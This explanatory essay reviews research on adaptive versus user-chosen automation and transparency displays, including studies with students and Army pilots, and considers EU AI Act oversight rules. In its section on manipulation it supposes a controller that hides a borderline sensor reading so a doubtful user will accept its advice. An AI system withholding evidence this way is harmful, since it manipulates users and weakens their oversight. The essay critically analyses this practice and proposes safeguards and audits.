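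People's wish for control can also hurt their performance. Operators in *Calibrating adaptable automation to individuals* (2019) performed better with an assigned level of automation than when they could choose one. In experiments by Lehman (2019), people tended to keep control of tasks even when the automation was highly reliable, so they ran out of time on some. Both findings concern who does the task, whereas choosing a display is a smaller decision because the user does the same task either way.

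### What the older debate found

Parasuraman, Barnes and Cosenzo (2007), in *Adaptive Automation for Human-Robot Teaming in Future Command and Control Systems*, describe the choice as a trade-off. The system's behaviour is less predictable if it switches the automation itself, but the operator has more to do if switching is left to them. They add that skilled operators may refuse to let a computer decide when they get help.

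The case for adaptive automation in military robots is based partly on a 1997 experiment by Hilburn and colleagues with military air traffic controllers. An aid that calculated descent paths reduced the controllers' workload more when it came on only in heavy traffic than when it was always on. But the experiment did not test letting controllers switch the aid on themselves, and the system responded to the traffic, not to an estimate of their mental state.

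Miller and Parasuraman (2007), in *Designing for Flexible Interaction Between Humans and Automation*, argue for adaptable automation and propose that people delegate to a machine as they would to a human team, giving detailed instructions or only a general task. Their model is a sports team's playbook, in which the name of a play conveys a whole plan because everyone already knows it. This could keep instructing the machine manageable. Parasuraman, Barnes and Cosenzo (2007) called the evidence for delegation preliminary and said it was unclear whether the benefits would last under heavy workload and stress.

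A 2012 experiment by Sauer and colleagues compared letting users set the level of automation with letting the system set it. Thirty-six people ran a simulated industrial process, partly under loud noise. One group changed the level themselves. For a second group, the system changed it after certain events, and for a third, it did so when their performance dropped. None of the three arrangements clearly improved performance. People who had control managed the process more actively and felt more confident, while those whose automation responded to their performance reported the most workload, fatigue and anxiety.

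*Teaming With Technology* (Johnson, 2025) suggests that operators may worry that the system will take over whenever they falter. A display that adds explanations after a user's mistakes could feel like a reprimand for the same reason, though Sauer's experiment did not vary the display.

Johnson's meta-analysis of 35 studies found that changing the automation during use reduced workload by about 0.5 standard deviations and improved performance by about 0.35, compared with fixed automation or manual work. But it counted a change as adaptive whether the system or the user started it, so the pooled results don't show which of them should control the automation.

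### When users chose the display

Tatasciore, Bennett and colleagues (2025), in *Adaptable Automation Transparency*, let users set the level of transparency in the task with the Recommender, which advises them which of two unmanned vehicles to send. The Recommender was right 80% of the time. The researchers expected people who had asked for the graphs of its calculation to study them more carefully, and so to catch more of its mistakes.

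In the first experiment, 73 students completed 150 missions each. In 100 of these, the low- and high-transparency displays appeared in random order. In the other 50, students viewed the mission for six seconds, then chose a display before seeing the advice. Each mission was labeled low or high risk, and mistakes on high-risk missions reduced their cash bonus more.

The second experiment, with 88 new students, had no preview and no risk labels. Students completed 50 missions with low transparency, 50 with high transparency, and 50 that started with low transparency but let them press a button at any time to see the rest of the information.

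| | First experiment | Second experiment |
|---|---|---|
| Missions with high transparency chosen | 39% | 43% |
| Students who never chose it | 12 of 73 | 21 of 88 |
| Students who always chose it | 4 of 73 | 12 of 88 |

Across both experiments, students chose high transparency on 41% of missions, although the extra information appeared immediately and did not clutter the screen. They chose it more often when a mission looked hard. In the first experiment, they rated the difficulty of missions where they wanted the extra information at 5.5 out of 10 on average, and the others at 3.9. Risk made no significant difference, as they chose high transparency on 40% of high-risk missions and 37% of low-risk ones.

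Students were no better at telling right advice from wrong when they could choose the transparency level than with either fixed display. In the first experiment, they accepted 88% of correct advice with low transparency, 92% with high transparency and 91% when they chose. Their rejection of wrong advice did not differ significantly. Showing the graphs on a random 39% of missions should have raised acceptance of correct advice from 88% to nearly 90%, so acceptance was only about a point higher when students chose for themselves.

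Having a choice did not consistently affect workload or trust either. Students reported more workload with a choice than with fixed displays, but only in the first experiment. In the second, they trusted the Recommender more with a choice than with fixed low transparency, but no more than with fixed high transparency.

The experiments were a weak test of user choice. Even the fixed high-transparency display did not significantly improve students' ability to tell right advice from wrong, so students had little to gain from choosing the level well. When Tatasciore and colleagues combined six of their group's experiments, however, high transparency improved this ability, sped up decisions and reduced workload. The improved ability came from accepting more right advice rather than rejecting more wrong advice. On this task, a designer could leave the graphs on, since hiding them saves the user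 no effort on average.

It is also unclear whether the students chose badly. They tended to open the graphs on harder missions, where they would have made more mistakes anyway, so comparing missions with and without the graphs can't show how much the graphs helped. An experiment could settle this by ignoring the student's choice on a few randomly selected missions. Difficulty may be a poor guide to when help is useful, as Giacchetta and colleagues found with fraudulent emails.

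About one student in five never asked for the extra information. If users like these include people who trust a system too much, explanations given only on request will never reach those who most need them. The experiments did not relate students' trust to their choices, so they can't show whether this is the case.

### Army pilots and two kinds of control

Vogl, Atchley and colleagues (2026), in *Designing Adaptive Automation for Aviation*, argued more strongly for leaving the choice to the user. Their US Army study, completed in November 2025, had 24 military pilots with an average of about 2,590 flight hours. The pilots did four tasks at once on a computer: responding to warning lights, setting radios, keeping a moving circle on target and balancing fuel tanks.

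Software estimated users' workload from the combination of tasks under way. When the estimate rose above a limit, the system took over a task, and when it fell below a lower limit, the system gave a task back. In either case, it could offer the change or make it without asking. Vogl and colleagues call the first a voluntary handoff and the second a forced one.

The researchers combined each kind of handoff with two displays. The opaque display had only the switches for automating tasks. The transparent one added a panel showing the estimated workload and the limits that triggered a handoff. The panel also let pilots adjust some of the system's decision rules, so the two displays differed in control as well as information. Each pilot worked for ten minutes under each of the four combinations.

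Vogl and colleagues report that the transparent display raised workload. Their test combined ten measures, including performance scores, and found a significant difference between the displays. But the pilots did not report significantly more workload, and some of the published averages point the other way:

| Average over both kinds of handoff | Opaque | Transparent |
|---|---|---|
| Workload questionnaire (0 to 100) | 61.4 | 61.0 |
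| Workload rating during the task (1 to 10) | 5.2 | 5.3 |
| Multitasking efficiency | 0.63 | 0.80 |
| Score for responding to warning lights | 65.2 | 67.5 |

Only the last two measures differed significantly on their own. The report says both were worse with the transparent display, but its averages show both were better. The researchers had reversed the signs of the performance scores so that higher numbers would mean more workload, and the table above restores the original signs. Either the published averages or the report's interpretation must be reversed.

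Vogl and colleagues' finding about pilots' awareness has the same problem. They conclude that the opaque display helped pilots anticipate what would happen next, but pilots' average score on questions that tested this was 0.29 out of 1 with the opaque display and 0.63 with the transparent one. The study is therefore weak evidence that showing more information overloads pilots.

The results for handoffs are more consistent. Pilots scored 69% on the radio task with voluntary handoffs and 44% with forced ones. They also answered questions about the state of the system more accurately with voluntary handoffs (about 0.84, against 0.64). One question was which tasks had recently been automated, which is easier to remember for a pilot who pressed the switch.

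Vogl and colleagues also conclude that voluntary handoffs improved trust, based mostly on where pilots looked. While the fuel task was automated, pilots spent an average of 13% of their viewing time on it with voluntary handoffs and 26% with forced ones. Their questionnaire ratings of trust did not differ significantly between the two conditions. Looking less at an automated task may show trust, but it isn't necessarily an improvement when the automation makes mistakes.

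The report recommends an opaque display by default, voluntary handoffs, and transparency on demand or during training and quieter parts of a flight. But pilots in the experiment could choose only whether to hand over a task, not whether to open or close the panel, which the experimenters controlled. The benefits of voluntary handoffs may not extend to a button for explanations, and the students who had such a button did not use the Recommender's advice any better.

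### Sharing the decision

The system can propose a change and leave the decision to the user. Parasuraman, Barnes and Cosenzo suggest two versions of this for automation. In one, the system asks for permission, and in the other, it announces a change and goes ahead unless the operator objects.

A system can ask the operator's permission before changing the transparency level, or change it unless the operator objects. The two approaches differ most when the operator is too busy to answer. The first then leaves the level unchanged, although the operator may need help most at that moment, while the second changes it even if the system's estimate of trust or workload is wrong.

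Whether the system should wait for the user's approval before changing a display may depend on whether the change adds or removes information. A searcher can ignore an extra sensor bar but can't consult one that has disappeared, so the system could add the bar without waiting for an answer and ask before removing it. This would work less well for a driver, because graphics laid over the road can distract even someone who tries to ignore them.

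Users may welcome suggestions about their displays. Bunt built a system that recommended changes to a program's interface, explained them and estimated how much time they would save. Users decided whether to accept the changes, and preferred this to customising the interface without help. However, they were not making urgent decisions. If considering a suggestion takes 2 seconds, suggestions at all 15 buildings would take up half a minute of the searcher's time.

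The controller could ask less often by acting alone when one display looks clearly best and asking only when two look about equally good, since the answer could then change its choice. The answer would also help it estimate the user's state. A searcher who opens the images after the robot recommends light armour probably has some doubt about the recommendation, but one who leaves them closed may either trust the robot or be too busy to look.

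Explanations on request avoid unwanted suggestions altogether. Tatasciore and colleagues describe an earlier experiment in which people either opened information as they needed it or stepped through all of it in a fixed order. Those who could choose opened the fuller information on 68% of trials. They decided faster and trusted the system more, with similar accuracy. This is a good reason not to make people read everything, but the experiment didn't include a display that left all the information in view.

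A button works only if users can tell when to press it. The armour robot's bare report doesn't show how doubtful the advice is, so it gives the searcher no reason to ask for the images. A minimum display should therefore include both the advice and a sign that it is doubtful, such as "no gunmen, borderline reading". The system could then adapt everything beyond that minimum.

Users can also make their choices before the task, when they have time to think. In Miller's *Delegation Architectures*, an operator can set goals, give a full or partial plan, name things to avoid or require, or state general priorities. The machine works within those instructions and reports when it can't follow them. If a display worked this way, a pilot could require fuel warnings at all times, rule out long explanations during landing and leave the rest to the system.

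Such instructions should also shape what the system communicates. Miller (2014) argues in *Delegation and transparency* that an automated system cannot save people mental effort if they have to know everything it is doing and why. If an operator has told a drone to avoid a valley, for example, the drone need not explain every turn it makes to stay out of the valley, but it should report if the only safe route goes through it.

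Advance instructions require users to foresee what they will need. A pilot who rules out explanations during landing may need one when an unfamiliar fault appears. An exception for serious faults would help, but someone would still have to decide which faults count as serious.

### Whether hiding reasoning is manipulation

A system that adapts to trust chooses what to show partly to influence the user's opinion of it. One could object that this manipulates the user, even if everything on the screen is true.

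Suppose the robot correctly recommends light armour, but its sensor reading was borderline. The controller predicts that a doubtful searcher would reject the advice after seeing the bar that shows the reading, so it hides the bar. The searcher follows the advice and saves time, but loses the chance to weigh the robot's evidence. Had the advice been wrong, seeing the bar could have prevented an injury.

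Every display leaves something out, but users of a fixed display can learn what it never shows. When a display changes with estimated trust, the user may not be able to tell whether a warning is missing because there is no problem or because the system predicted that the warning would lower their trust too far.

Designers can reply that they want trust to be accurate rather than high. A good teacher chooses examples according to what a student misunderstands, and few people would call that manipulation. The comparison holds best when the system corrects a user's mistake by adding evidence. It is weaker when the system hides evidence, and it fails when the system shows something false, as Srinivasan and Thomason's message that the AI was "thinking" did. A company that sells the system also has a reason to prefer high trust, so users can't assume the company's idea of the right level matches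 theirs.

One safeguard is to tell users that the display changes, what it responds to and when it is hiding something, though this may alter how well the adaptation works. Under the threshold rule, people who knew that a trust rating above 8 brought up a counter-explanation might dismiss it as routine, or rate their trust at 8 to avoid it. Designers could test this by explaining the rule to a random half of the participants. If the adaptation helps only people who don't know the rule, the rule is hard to defend.

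Another safeguard is to limit what the system may withhold. It could change the size, order and timing of information as long as the user can open everything in one step. A stricter rule would let the system add evidence in response to estimated trust but never remove it, so only high workload could shorten the display. An outside expert could check whether a controller follows this rule by examining its design. The armour controller would break the rule, because it uses trust and workload together to choose among all three displays.

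Under these limits, a controller couldn't hide misleading evidence, which would sometimes leave the user worse off, as the age of the reports did in Wright and colleagues' first convoy experiment. Designers could respond by removing the age for everyone or explaining what it means, instead of hiding it from selected users.

Audits could show whether withholding information does harm. The system would have to record what it showed and hid, its estimates of the user's trust and workload, the user's decision and whether the advice was right. It would also have to show everything on some randomly chosen occasions. Otherwise, auditors could not separate the effect of hiding information from the effects of the trust or workload that led the system to hide it.

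Such an audit needs a lot of data if the system is usually right. If 95% of 10,000 pieces of advice are right, 500 are wrong. A system that shows everything on a random 5% of occasions will do so for only about 25 of those 500. An acceptance rate near 50% measured on 25 cases has a standard error of 10 percentage points, so the audit could easily miss a harmful effect.

### The EU AI Act

The European Union's AI Act of 2024 regulates transparency and human oversight for AI systems it classes as high-risk, including many recruitment tools. Article 13 requires such a system to be transparent enough for the organisation using it to interpret its output and use it appropriately. The system must also come with instructions that cover its accuracy, limitations and human oversight arrangements.

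Article 14 requires the system to be designed so that the people who oversee it can understand its abilities and limits, interpret its output, override it and stop it. The design must also help them stay aware of the tendency to rely on the system too much, which the Act calls automation bias.

Neither article sets a fixed amount of information for the screen, so they leave room for an adaptive display. A recruitment tool could still meet both requirements if it shortened its explanations for a busy manager and kept the full version one click away. A tool that hid the uncertainty in its output from managers who seemed distrustful would be much harder to reconcile with the articles, because the output would be harder to interpret in the cases where that mattered.

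The Act originally applied these requirements to recruitment tools from 2 August 2026. In November 2025 the European Commission proposed postponing that date to 2 December 2027 at the latest, so a tool's current obligations depend on the outcome of that proposal. Articles 13 and 14 do not cover purely military systems or apply directly to cars or civil aircraft, which have their own safety legislation.

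Article 5's separate ban on manipulation has applied since February 2025 and is not limited to high-risk systems. It covers purposefully manipulative or deceptive techniques that distort people's behaviour by appreciably impairing their ability to make an informed decision, and that cause or are reasonably likely to cause significant harm. Hiding a borderline reading to win a user's agreement would not automatically meet all of these conditions, but the system would be much harder to defend if a record showed that its designers knew this practice led to injuries.
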